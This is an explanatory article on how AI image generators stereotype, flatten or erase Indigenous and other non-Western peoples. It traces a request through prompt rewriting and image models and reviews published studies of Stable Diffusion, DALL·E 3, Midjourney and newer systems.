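# Stereotyped images of non-Western cultures in AI image generators, and the choice to abstract or omit people

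## What an image generator does with a request for a cultural scene

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini assistant both include one, and researchers and hobbyists run openly released models such as Stable Diffusion on their own computers. OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users were making 4 billion images a week.

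When a prompt names an Indigenous people or another non-Western group, the picture often shows traditional costume and a setting like a museum diorama, whatever the person is supposed to be doing. Researchers have tested many generators for this, and companies and designers have tried several remedies, including leaving people out or reducing them to outlines. Whether a remedy helps depends partly on which part of the system introduces the stereotype, and in a commercial generator several parts could. The easiest way to find them is to follow one request, such as "an Indigenous family cooking at home", through the system.

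Those six words specify a category of people, a relationship, an activity and a place. They leave open which people, in which country and decade, how many of them and how old, what they are wearing, what the walls are made of, what is in the pot, and whether the result is a photograph or a painting. The generator has to fill in these details to produce a finished picture, because the mother's sleeve must have some colour and the pot must stand on something.

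### From the chat window to the finished picture

In ChatGPT, the request goes first to the language model that also answers ordinary questions. When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023, that model was GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document released with the launch, GPT-4 talked with the user and then wrote the prompt for the image model. Earlier conversation can supply many of the details missing from the request. If the user has been asking about a school project on the Sámi of northern Norway, the language model has reason to write "Sámi" in the prompt. With no earlier conversation, it has only the six words of the request. It could ask which people the user means, but OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to respond to vague requests by filling in interesting details.

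This filling-in is prompt revision, in which a language model automatically rewrites a user's prompt before the image is made. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for customers who used DALL·E 3 through the Azure cloud, gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", which is also six words. The revised prompt has 86 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The customer asked for none of these, but most customers would probably be content, since a postcard view of Seattle is roughly what they wanted. For the Indigenous family, the same procedure has to supply a dwelling, clothes and a dish. The stereotypical choices are a tipi, buckskin and an open fire. How often a rewriter adds them would have to be measured, but nothing in the procedure favours modern details such as a gas stove.

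OpenAI's current tool for developers still revises requests. The sample request in OpenAI's *Image generation* guide is for a tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised version resolves an ambiguity by putting the scarf on the otter, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A developer can read the revised text in a separate field of the response.

OpenAI also used rewriting in DALL·E 3 to vary the people shown, because early testers' pictures of people came out mostly white, young and female. It did this for "ungrounded" prompts, which left such attributes unstated. This kind of rule suits the Indigenous family prompt poorly, because the prompt names a group and so would pass a check for missing ethnicity, yet it leaves almost everything specific to the family unstated. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce its own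 biases, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes where the user had asked for none. Azure customers couldn't switch the rewriting off, so anyone who tested DALL·E 3 there tested the rewriter and the image model together.

In many generators, a neural network called a text encoder then converts each word or piece of a word in the revised prompt into a list of numbers that steers the drawing. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. This encoder links "Indigenous" to the pictures people captioned with the word. If those were mostly festival photographs and archive portraits, the kitchen scene will take on some of their features. A word can also affect how the generator draws people it doesn't describe. OpenAI asked DALL·E 3 for a concert scene with a man on guitar and a woman on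 violin, whose ethnicity the prompt left out. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to come out Asian too, but describing him as African did not have the same effect.

What the image model does with the numbers depends on its design. DALL·E was a diffusion model, as OpenAI (2025) explained when it introduced the successor. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, moving towards a picture that fits the encoded prompt. The successor, built into the language model GPT-4o, is autoregressive: it generates a picture piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the earlier ones. OpenAI published few details, but heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* gives a likely reconstruction, in which the model outputs a sequence of tokens (codes that each stand for a bit of the image) and a separate network decodes them into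 pixels. If the tokens are t₁ to tₙ, the probability of a whole picture is a product:

p(picture | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, prompt)

Early tokens therefore constrain later ones. Once the first tokens have produced a wall of rough logs, a microwave beside it becomes improbable. The newsletter Interconnects guesses that GPT-4o then passes this draft to a diffusion model for finishing. It also argues that a single model that reads the request and draws the image is easier to control than a system in which one model rewrites the request and another draws it, which could produce elephants when the user had asked for no elephants.

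In either design, the model fills in whatever the prompt still leaves open from patterns in its training pictures. Randomness makes each result slightly different but doesn't change the typical result much. OpenAI noted that DALL·E 3 could return very similar pictures for the same loosely worded request if the prompt wasn't rewritten to add variety.

In ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers screen the request before any drawing starts, and a "safety reasoning model" checks the input text and images as well as the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations of its rules. In the standard mode, the system drew 685 pictures that broke the rules (22.0%), and the filters caught 658 of them (96.1%). In the slower "thinking" mode, which can reason and search the web before it draws, only 6.7% of the pictures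 broke the rules, because OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into an acceptable one.

Those are good catch rates for the things the filters test for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* divides its results into sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing and a remaining category that includes religious figures. A stereotyped image, such as a family in buckskin with a tipi where the user expected a kitchen, fits none of these categories, so it reaches the user unless something else in the picture triggers a filter.

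### "Indigenous" and "non-Western"

The word "Indigenous" in a prompt gives little information about what a picture should show, because it is a political and legal category. It describes peoples who lived in a territory before colonisation or before the present state drew its borders, and who have kept some of their own institutions. Under Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (1989), a people's own identification as Indigenous is a fundamental criterion. The Sámi of northern Europe, the Māori of New Zealand, the Diné (Navajo) of the south-western United States, the Ainu of Japan and the Quechua of the Andes are all Indigenous, but they share no garment, house or dish. There is therefore no correct generic picture of an Indigenous family. Any picture shows either a particular people or a mixture that matches no real people, such as a Plains headdress worn with an Andean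 shawl.

Naming the people in a request greatly narrows the range of images that fit it, but many scenes still do. For example, a picture of a Māori family making spaghetti in an Auckland flat fits a request for "a Māori family cooking at home."

"Non-Western" is broader still, since it defines a group only by what it isn't. Japan, Nigeria, Iran and Samoa have little in common except being outside the West. The two categories also overlap only partly, because the Sámi and the Diné live in Western states. The term is useless for describing what an image should show, but it has some use for describing the generators themselves. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 generally tends towards a Western point of view, and "non-Western" roughly covers the people and places that such a system treats as departures from its norm.

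### Words for what goes wrong

Critics of these pictures use several terms that overlap, and the kitchen scene helps to separate them.

A stereotype is a fixed, simplified idea of a group that gets applied to its members regardless of who they are. The Indigenous family in buckskin by the fire is a stereotype, and would still be one if some family did dress that way for dinner. Exoticism is the overuse of a few features of a culture, such as a headdress, in a way that makes an image less accurate and crowds out the rest of the prompt. For example, the mother might wear a feathered war bonnet that fills so much of the frame that no food is visible. The bonnet would be inaccurate because Plains nations such as the Lakota reserve it for people who have earned it, and the image would omit the cooking that the prompt asked for.

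Cultural flattening means reducing a varied culture to a narrow set of words or visual features that are applied to every subject. For example, a user might ask for a Diné dentist, a Diné teenager at a skate park and a Diné wedding, and each time get people in turquoise jewellery in front of the same red mesa. Any one of these pictures might pass without complaint, so the flattening shows up only across several of them.

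Without the word "Indigenous," the same request produces the unmarked default, the kind of person or place a system shows when the prompt names no group or country. For "a family cooking at home," that might be a white couple and two children around a kitchen island. This makes a modern kitchen look like something that doesn't belong to groups outside the default. The default can also cause erasure, the absence of a group from images where its members would be expected. An example would be an image of a school classroom in Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada, with no Inuit children.

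Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, rather than by denying its members a job, loan or service. For example, a textbook chapter on family life might have a dozen generated illustrations in which the only Indigenous family is also the only one cooking outdoors, in what looks like 1870. The pictures don't exclude an Indigenous pupil from anything, but they teach that pupil and the rest of the class that Indigenous families belong to the past.

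### Which system a study tested

Most published tests used Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E 3, and OpenAI has since replaced its generator several times. The table covers OpenAI's generators, and the shutdown dates for the GPT-Image models come from the company's retirement schedule and developer guide.

| System | Release | What changed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | GPT-4 writes the prompt for a separate diffusion model | Withdrawn |
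| GPT-4o image generation (gpt-image-1) | March 2025 | The chat model itself generates the picture | Shut down for developers on 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | General improvement on gpt-image-1 | Shutdown date for developers: 1 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (gpt-image-2) | April 2026 | Optional reasoning and web search before drawing | Shutdown date for developers: 10 February 2027 |
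| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Edits keep more of the existing picture | Available |
| Images 2.6 | November 2026 | Faster generation, animated images | Newest |

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI removed the model from its developer interface on 12 May, then announced that the last way to use it, a special-purpose version of ChatGPT, would end on 30 August.

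Google has similarly replaced its image models. It told developers to move off its older Imagen models, which it planned to shut down from 17 August 2026, according to Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. The replacements are nicknamed Nano Banana. Nano Banana 2 (officially Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) and Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) became generally available in May 2026, and a version 2.1 followed. On 8 December Google launched Nano Banana 3. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) describes it as open to all Gemini users aged 18 and over.

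A finding about DALL·E 3 therefore applies to a prompt rewriter and an image model that readers can no longer try. Some of it probably carries over to newer systems, because they also learn from online pictures and revise prompts, but only testing can show how much. A result is hard to interpret without the model's name and the date.

### What a designer can do about it

The people who build or use these systems can intervene at several points in the process. They can diversify the images by rewriting the prompt so that the families, clothes and kitchens vary from one picture to the next. They can refuse the request and return a message instead of a picture. They can omit the people and show the culture through a place or objects, such as the stove, the pot and the table laid for five. They can abstract the people, drawing the family as silhouettes or as faceless, flat or geometric figures.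 Or they can find out which people the user has in mind and depict them specifically, in a kitchen that members of that people would recognise.

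## How the generators draw Indigenous peoples

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) prompted generators for people cooking. The generators drew British cooks in kitchens, wearing aprons and chefs' hats, and Indigenous Americans cooking on the ground. The prompts were part of an attempt to measure, across 16 countries, how much a picture changes when the person in it does something different.

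### Does the activity change the picture?

The theory behind the test is that generators apply a stereotype whatever else the prompt says, so that a Mexican golfer and a Mexican office worker both get a sombrero. The test is to keep the nationality fixed, vary the activity and check whether the clothes change too.

Ghosh and colleagues generated pictures of people from 13 countries of the "Global South" (Egypt, Libya, Tunisia, Sudan and Ethiopia in Africa; Mexico, Honduras, Colombia and Venezuela in Latin America; Bangladesh, India and Indonesia in Asia; and Papua New Guinea). For comparison, they included the USA, the UK and Australia from the "Global North", whose people earlier research had found closest to Stable Diffusion's default person. Each prompt named a country and an activity, as in "Person from Libya getting groceries". The activities were being at home, being at work, cooking,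 shopping for groceries, hiking, taking a flight, and playing tennis, golf or soccer. Between March and May 2025 they generated 25 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly released model, and added single pictures from DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT for comparison.

They then compared each Stable Diffusion picture with a baseline for the same country, such as "Person from Libya" with no activity. CLIP, the model whose text encoder steers Stable Diffusion, can also turn a picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

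cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow. Suppose each list had only two entries and the baseline picture's list was (3, 4). If the hiking picture's list was (4, 3), the similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so hiking would have changed the picture little. If it was (5, 0), the similarity would be 15/25 = 0.60. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

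The authors took a high score as a sign that the same outfit appeared whatever the person was doing, and a low score as a sign that the clothes suited the activity. The table gives the scores for nine of the 16 countries.

| Country | Average similarity to baseline | Lowest-scoring activity | Highest-scoring activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.36 | At home, 0.29 | At work, 0.48 |
| UK | 0.42 | At home, 0.38 | Cooking, 0.44 |
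| Australia | 0.42 | Groceries, 0.32 | Cooking, 0.52 |
| Colombia | 0.63 | Flight, 0.46 | Groceries, 0.79 |
| India | 0.70 | Sports, 0.61 | Hiking and at home, 0.76 |
| Egypt | 0.73 | Sports, 0.68 | At home, 0.81 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | Flight, 0.59 | At home, 0.87 |
| Sudan | 0.81 | Sports, 0.71 | Hiking, 0.92 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.88 | Sports, 0.73 | At home, 0.93 |

The Northern countries average 0.40 and the Southern ones 0.74. No Southern country's average is close to a Northern country's, but scores for single activities overlap. For example, a Colombian on a flight (0.46) differs more from the baseline than an Australian cooking (0.52).

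The pictures fit the scores. Americans and Britons played golf in polo shirts and hiked with trekking poles. Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while cooking and taking flights, and Sudanese people wore white robes and turbans throughout. Papua New Guinea, whose mostly Indigenous population speaks more than 800 languages, had the highest score. Stable Diffusion drew its people shirtless, in face paint and ornaments, whether they were at work or buying groceries.

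### Adding the word "Indigenous"

Prompts for a person from the USA or Australia gave mostly light-skinned people. University of Washington researchers reported in 2023 that this default tends to leave out Indigenous people. So Ghosh and colleagues ran similar activities with the word "Indigenous" in the prompt, again with 25 pictures each.

Adding "Indigenous" to the prompt changed the clothes, the place and the work. Indigenous Americans and Indigenous Australians appeared in headgear, ornaments and "traditional" dress whatever they were doing. When prompted for people wearing caps, the model drew Americans in baseball caps but still drew Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the stereotype persists, because the prompt specified the headwear and the model drew something else.

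The settings also differed. Americans and Australians at work sat at desks with papers and computers, while Indigenous people at work handled sticks and twigs in what looked like countryside. Australians socialised in an apartment, and Indigenous Australians socialised on the ground outdoors. The generator drew Americans in parliament seated in an official chamber, but it drew Indigenous Americans in parliament gathered around a fire. The United States has a Congress, not a parliament, but the prompts for both groups had this error, so it doesn't explain the difference.

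### Caste, religion and region in India

The paper repeats the exercise within one Southern country to see whether groups that face discrimination there fare worse than the national average. Each prompt produced 25 Stable Diffusion pictures and one from DALL·E 3, and the paper publishes matched pairs.

Some pairs contrast Brahmins, the most privileged caste in Hindu society, with Dalits, whom the caste system places outside and below its four ranks. The Brahmin student reads in a well-furnished room and the Dalit student at a low table in a bare one. A Brahmin professor sits in what looks like a classroom, while a Dalit professor teaches outdoors with students on the ground. At a temple, the Brahmin is inside and the Dalit outside, which matches a form of exclusion Dalits have faced.

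When the prompt included "Muslim," the images showed people in religious headwear instead of the headwear for their job. A Hindu surgeon wore a scrub cap, while a Muslim surgeon wore a skullcap. A Muslim bowler for the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, although India has a long history of Muslim bowlers who played without one. The prompt for a Hindu person going to school produced a boy, while the prompt for a Muslim person produced a girl in a headscarf.

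The third comparison, which covers the Northeast, comes closest to India's Indigenous peoples. The region includes Nagaland and Meghalaya, two states where most people belong to groups that India classes as Scheduled Tribes. In the images, a university speaker from Delhi addressed a full auditorium of people wearing many colours. The speaker from Nagaland seemed to be outdoors, and everyone wore red. A shopkeeper from Meghalaya and a conference delegate from Assam also wore red. The authors suggest that the colour may come from traditional dress in the region, but say they lack the background to be sure.

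### How far to trust the scores

Cosine similarity is measured over the whole picture, including the room or landscape behind the person. This may be why sport gives the lowest similarity for eight of the 13 Southern countries, since a pitch or a court changes a picture a good deal even if the player's headgear stays on. The authors checked by hand for images of people in similar clothes of different colours that might have scored too low, and found none. They don't describe a check for the opposite error, in which different clothes against a similar background score too high.

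A second problem is that the paper doesn't report a noise floor, the similarity between two pictures made from the same baseline prompt. If Stable Diffusion draws Americans in great variety and Papua New Guineans nearly alike, Americans will score lower even where the activity has no effect. Such uniformity would still be cultural flattening, but the gap in scores would be weaker evidence that the model ignored the activity. A high score also doesn't prove that a picture is inaccurate, since white robes and turbans are common in Sudan, as the authors note.

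The paper is also inconsistent. The main text reports 25 pictures per prompt, but the appendix reports 480 prompts run twice each, or 960 pictures. The American hiking score is 0.37 in one place and 0.47 in another (the first fits the national average of 0.36). The introduction describes feathered headgear in pictures of Papua New Guineans, but the results section reports none. A gap as large as the one between 0.40 and 0.74 would probably remain if these inconsistencies were corrected, but the scores for single activities are rough.

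The paper gives no scores for the Indigenous and Indian cases. It describes pictures its authors picked out as salient, without counting how many of each 25 showed a headdress or a fire. DALL·E 3's single pictures show that it could produce the same stereotypes, but not how often it did. All four authors grew up in India, and none claims an Indigenous American or Australian background. They acknowledge that their experience doesn't let them identify the visual details of particular peoples, and that a word like "Indigenous" merges many peoples. No member of the groups drawn in the American and Australian pictures judged the results.

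*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) counted clothing instead of measuring similarity and found a milder result. The study generated 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of 206 nationalities, five everyday activities and two models, DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 28.4% of them the person wore traditional attire, which in several cases was impractical for the activity. Such attire was disproportionately common for nationalities from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. Because the prompts named nationalities, the figure doesn't show how the generators draw Indigenous minorities within a country.

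### Two houses in Australia

Stereotypes also appear when the prompt doesn't ask for a person. Leaver and Srdarov (2025), in *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, analysed about 700 pictures from Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL·E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They made the pictures in May 2024 from 55 prompts (Leaver and Srdarov, *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*). They kept the prompts as short as possible, left each tool on its default settings and took the first results. This design shows what a tool supplies when the user says almost nothing, which is a different question from the one Ghosh and colleagues asked. It can't show whether more detail would have helped.

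Meta AI drew a suburban brick house with a lawn, a neat garden and a swimming pool for "an Australian's house". It drew a grass-roofed hut on red dirt for "an Aboriginal Australian's house", with a fire pit in front and Aboriginal-style motifs on the outside walls. The same contrast appeared in all five tools. Most Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people live in cities and regional towns, so the hut poorly represents even the average home.

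Leaver and Srdarov chose not to publish the pictures that prompts for a "typical Aboriginal Australian family" returned. They describe tropes of wild, uncivilised and sometimes hostile natives, and they were concerned that the pictures might draw on images of people who have died, which rightfully belong to First Nations people. Readers therefore can't check the description against the pictures, and the article doesn't report how often the tropes appeared.

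They repeated the house test on 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5. ChatGPT drew the Australian's house as a photorealistic red-brick family home. It drew the Aboriginal Australian's house as a cartoonish hut in the outback, with a fire burning and a sky of dot painting. By then ChatGPT had moved from DALL·E 3 to the generator built into GPT-4o, so the contrast persisted after a change in how the system makes pictures. This is only one pair of images, but the difference in style is itself revealing, because only the Australian's house looks like a real place.

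### New Zealand's colonial past

Period dress is correct in a picture of the past, so images from historical prompts should be judged instead by which parts of the past the generator shows. Olli Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, gave OpenAI's Sora open-ended prompts about New Zealand between the 1700s and the 1860s. Hellmann reports in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (2025) that the same prompt repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures.

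The prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as ornament. The picture had no food gardens and no pā (fortified Māori settlements). Hellmann compares it with the landscapes of John Gully and other nineteenth-century colonial painters, who showed the country as untouched, unclaimed and therefore free for settlers to take. The picture misleads by leaving out the evidence that people owned and worked the land, though nothing in it is an anachronism.

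The prompt "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak against a plain background. Hellmann sees a strong resemblance to cartes de visite, small photographs on card for which European photographers posed Māori sitters and often supplied the props. In the 1860s, Māori communities were fighting colonial forces that wanted to impose British authority and confiscate land. A single studio portrait is a fair response to the prompt, but when every result is a studio portrait, the images leave out the war. Hellmann's paper appeared in the New Zealand social science journal *Kōtuitui*, and Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa* summarises the result as Māori life that looks static and colonisation that looks peaceful.

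Generators can also make the opposite error and impose a modern Western habit on the past. KMWorld's *When AI's eyes are smiling* describes a comparison by the writer jenka, who set AI-generated "selfies" of Native American leaders beside real portraits from the mid-1800s. Only the AI-generated leaders grin. Few people of any background smiled for a camera then, so the portraits are weak evidence about Native American manners in particular, but the grins still come from present-day snapshots.

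Midjourney's captions also suggest a colonial influence. *'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,800 captions that Midjourney wrote for photographs of "human zoos", the nineteenth- and twentieth-century exhibitions that put colonised people on display. Its abstract reports cultural erasure in 54.5% of the captions, essentialism (treating a group as having one fixed nature) in 41.6% and dehumanisation in 11.1%. Captioning is a different task from drawing, and the photographs were already racist, but the captions often repeated the exhibitions' framing instead of describing what had been done to the people in them.

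### Peoples mixed together

Image generators can mix up peoples who live thousands of kilometres apart. In *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, McMullan and Stasiuk (2025) report that early versions of Midjourney produced what looked like African tribespeople when prompted with "Indigenous Australians". Another generated image showed an elderly First Nations man in a Papuan headdress. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular people and place, so even a purely Australian picture could wrongly combine details from different peoples. McMullan and Stasiuk describe individual observations and give no counts.

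Images that mix cultures also appear in commercial picture libraries. Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, reviewed AI-generated pictures on Adobe Stock with labels such as "Indigenous Australian". One man wore a Native American-style headband. A group of children looked South-East Asian, and others had random markings on their faces and bodies. Real body markings belong to specific groups, so inventing one is roughly like inventing a coat of arms, except that people may hold the real markings sacred. Adobe replied that the pictures reflect contributors' creative vision and that customers shouldn't take them as factual unless they carry an editorial label. Because contributors upload the pictures, readers can't tell from the review which generator made them or what the prompts said.

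Naming a tradition doesn't guarantee a better picture. AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* examined a picture that several history-themed Facebook pages had passed off as rock art of Wandjina, a creation spirit of the Kimberley region in Western Australia. The picture showed a thin figure about six metres high on a sandstone face. Experts and a local Indigenous artist said it looked nothing like Indigenous art from the region.

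Te Ao Māori News' *No mob, no country* (2026) describes "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal man who presents facts about Australian wildlife on social media pages called Bush Legend. His creator is a South African based in New Zealand. Jarren has no surname, no family and no mob (the word many Aboriginal people use for their own people). Viewers who know Aboriginal Australia would normally expect to learn where a presenter comes from, but Jarren has no place of origin.

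### Named peoples and newer models

Most of these tests used the words "Indigenous" or "Aboriginal", or the name of a country. There is less evidence about named peoples. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Midjourney, DALL·E and Leonardo.ai drew Sámi people with horns, according to Genusfotografen's Swedish blog post *Seven things I've learned from AI*. The models clearly responded to the name, and the horns may come from the reindeer in so many photographs of Sámi people. The Sámi AI Lab, which is training a model on the dress of one Sámi district, finds that standard tools lack the nuance for Sámi handcraft.

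In 2026, a news site illustrated a story about the Cree singer Donita Large with an AI-generated image of a woman, according to National Indigenous Times' *Cree artist Donita Large condemns use of AI image in news story*. The woman had darker skin than Large and wore accessories that Large called inauthentic. Nobody outside the publication knows the prompt, so these errors may come from the person who wrote it as much as from the model. In February 2026, the US radio programme Native America Calling discussed the large number of AI images and videos on social media with "vaguely Native" features and little authentic connection to any culture.

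These incidents don't show how often generators stereotype Indigenous people. No one seems to have published a test that counts how often generators released in 2026 do so when drawing Māori, Sámi, Inuit or Cherokee people, or the Adivasi, as many of India's tribal peoples call themselves. Newer systems could plausibly do better, since ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws and might find how people in a given town dress today. But a search can also return the same festival photographs and stock pictures that skewed the older models' images. Researchers could easily check by repeating the cap test, asking a generator 25 times for a Cherokee man in a baseball cap and counting the images that include feathers.

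## How they draw other national, religious and ethnic groups

The unmarked default is easiest to see when the prompt says almost nothing about the person. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, looked for it in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote 136 prompts, all variations on "a front-facing photo of a person". Some replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", and most added one of six continents or 27 countries. (The University of Washington (2023) press release counts 26 countries, but the paper lists 27.)

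They made 50 pictures for each prompt. To compare two prompts, they calculated the cosine similarity between every picture from one and every picture from the other, then averaged the 2,500 scores. They also sorted pairs of pictures by eye into five grades from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and these judgments agreed closely with the scores.

Images of a "person" with no nationality or gender specified were most similar to images of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and much less similar to images of people from Africa (0.43) and Asia (0.41). They were also more similar to images of a man (0.64) than to those of a woman (0.59) or a nonbinary person (0.41).

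The result for Oceania shows how a default can leave out a whole people. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" closely resembled pictures of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74), but not of Papua New Guineans (0.31). In the university's published samples, the people from Oceania, Australia and New Zealand are all light-skinned, so Aboriginal Australians and Māori are missing even from pictures of their own countries. Ghosh and Caliskan wrongly add that Indigenous peoples outnumber the descendants of colonisers across Oceania as a whole. Australia has more people than the rest of the region combined, and only about 4% of them are Indigenous. But Papua New Guinea alone has over a fifth of the region's people, so 50 pictures that matched the population would include about ten Papua New Guineans.

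Researchers found by accident that Stable Diffusion sexualizes women of some nationalities more than others. Their prompts asked only for front-facing photos, but for some prompts about women it returned black squares with a warning that the pictures were unsafe for work. The researchers ran the remaining pictures through a detector that estimates how likely a picture is to be sexually suggestive. The average score was 0.77 for Venezuelan women and 0.39 for Indian women, compared with 0.16 for British women and 0.13 for Japanese women.

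### The default person since 2023

Image generators much newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1 still default to light-skinned people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times per model, producing 3,200 pictures, and used face-analysis software to estimate race, gender and age.

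The software classed 95.9% of Google's people and 96.9% of OpenAI's as white. It found no Black or Asian people among Google's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people among OpenAI's. Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, but OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. The prompt's wording also affected OpenAI's model, which drew men for 99.2% of the "human being" prompts but women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts.

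The race figures depend on the software, and Balestri's measurements of skin colour give some reason to doubt them. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), the people in Google's images averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, and those in OpenAI's about 3.5. The software therefore labelled many people with medium skin as white. Balestri attributes part of the difference to the blush and warm make-up that the models put on women. The software may also label ambiguous faces as white, in which case the true white share is below 96%. But misclassification would not easily explain why the software recognised nobody as Black in 1,600 pictures of "a person" and its synonyms.

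Few users enter only "a person" as a prompt. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, tested prompts closer to a real request, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3 to generate images. Ferreira had ChatGPT write short scenes about a judge, a pastor, a poet and a rapper, and told it to leave out names and demographic details. In one scene, a poet gives a university lecture and a professor challenges the poet's interpretations. Each occupation had ten neutral and ten slightly negative scenes, for a total of 80 pictures.

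Ferreira expected the extra detail to reveal which situations the system associates with which groups, but the main figures were almost uniform. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Across the four occupations, the main figure was male in 76 of the 80 pictures. The main figure was white in 72, and seven of the eight exceptions were rappers. In the background, 25 pictures had non-white people and 60 had women. Counting everyone would therefore have suggested much more diversity than counting only the main figures.

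Ferreira suspects that the longer prompts bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying the people in a picture. This is plausible, since OpenAI aimed those measures at prompts that don't describe the person, and a system could misclassify five sentences of plot as a description. One person coded all the pictures, and the sample of 20 per occupation is small, but coding error is unlikely to explain the results for judges and pastors.

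### Adding a nationality

Naming a country in the prompt usually replaces the default person, often with a caricature. Three early studies established this for generators that are now obsolete. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that Stable Diffusion drew "an Ethiopian man and his car" as a scene of poverty but did not do so for an American, and that it could still show poverty when the prompt said "wealthy".

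In 2023 the news outlet Rest of World generated 3,000 Midjourney images, 100 for each combination of five subjects and six countries, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*. Midjourney tended to draw a person from Mexico as a man in a sombrero and a person from India as a sage-looking old man in a turban. Longreads' *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023) reports that "an American person" was usually a light-skinned woman in front of the US flag. Midjourney therefore caricatured Americans too when the prompt named their country.

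Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, extended the question to 135 nationalities. They took stereotypes from an existing list, such as "sombrero" for Mexicans, and kept those that a picture can show. Then they made 15 pictures per nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators saw each picture with a mixture of stereotypical and randomly chosen attributes and ticked the ones they could see. The authors calculated the ratio

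θ = (share of stereotypical attributes ticked) / (share of random attributes ticked)

and found that it averaged about 3. The ratio is unstable for single countries. It was 27 for Nigerians and infinite for Swedes and Togolese, because annotators ticked no random attributes for them at all.

The judges in these studies were annotators in the United States, journalists or the researchers themselves. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) instead used judges who had grown up in the ten countries depicted: India, China, Japan, Iran, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Canada, Poland and Germany. Its prompts came from the Cultural Atlas, an educational reference work that describes customs such as Indians touching an elder's feet in greeting. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into everyday scenes, and three raters familiar with the country checked each scene, which left 983 prompts about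 family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates.

OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux 1.0-dev generated the scenes. Three raters from the country scored each of the 3,637 pictures 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. They also said whether any fault was in something the prompt stated or in something that people from the country would take for granted. For example, a prompt for a Hindu wedding might mention the bride and groom, while an Indian viewer would also expect a priest and a sacred fire.

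The generators missed cultural expectations 44% of the time, counting every score below 1, including those for pictures that were partly right. Details stated in the prompt were at fault in 68% of these cases and unstated ones in 49%, with some pictures failing on both. Roughly one rating in five (0.44 × 0.49 ≈ 0.22) therefore involved a missing or wrong detail that the prompt had left to cultural knowledge. GPT-Image matched the prompts best (0.85 on average) and Flux worst (0.63).

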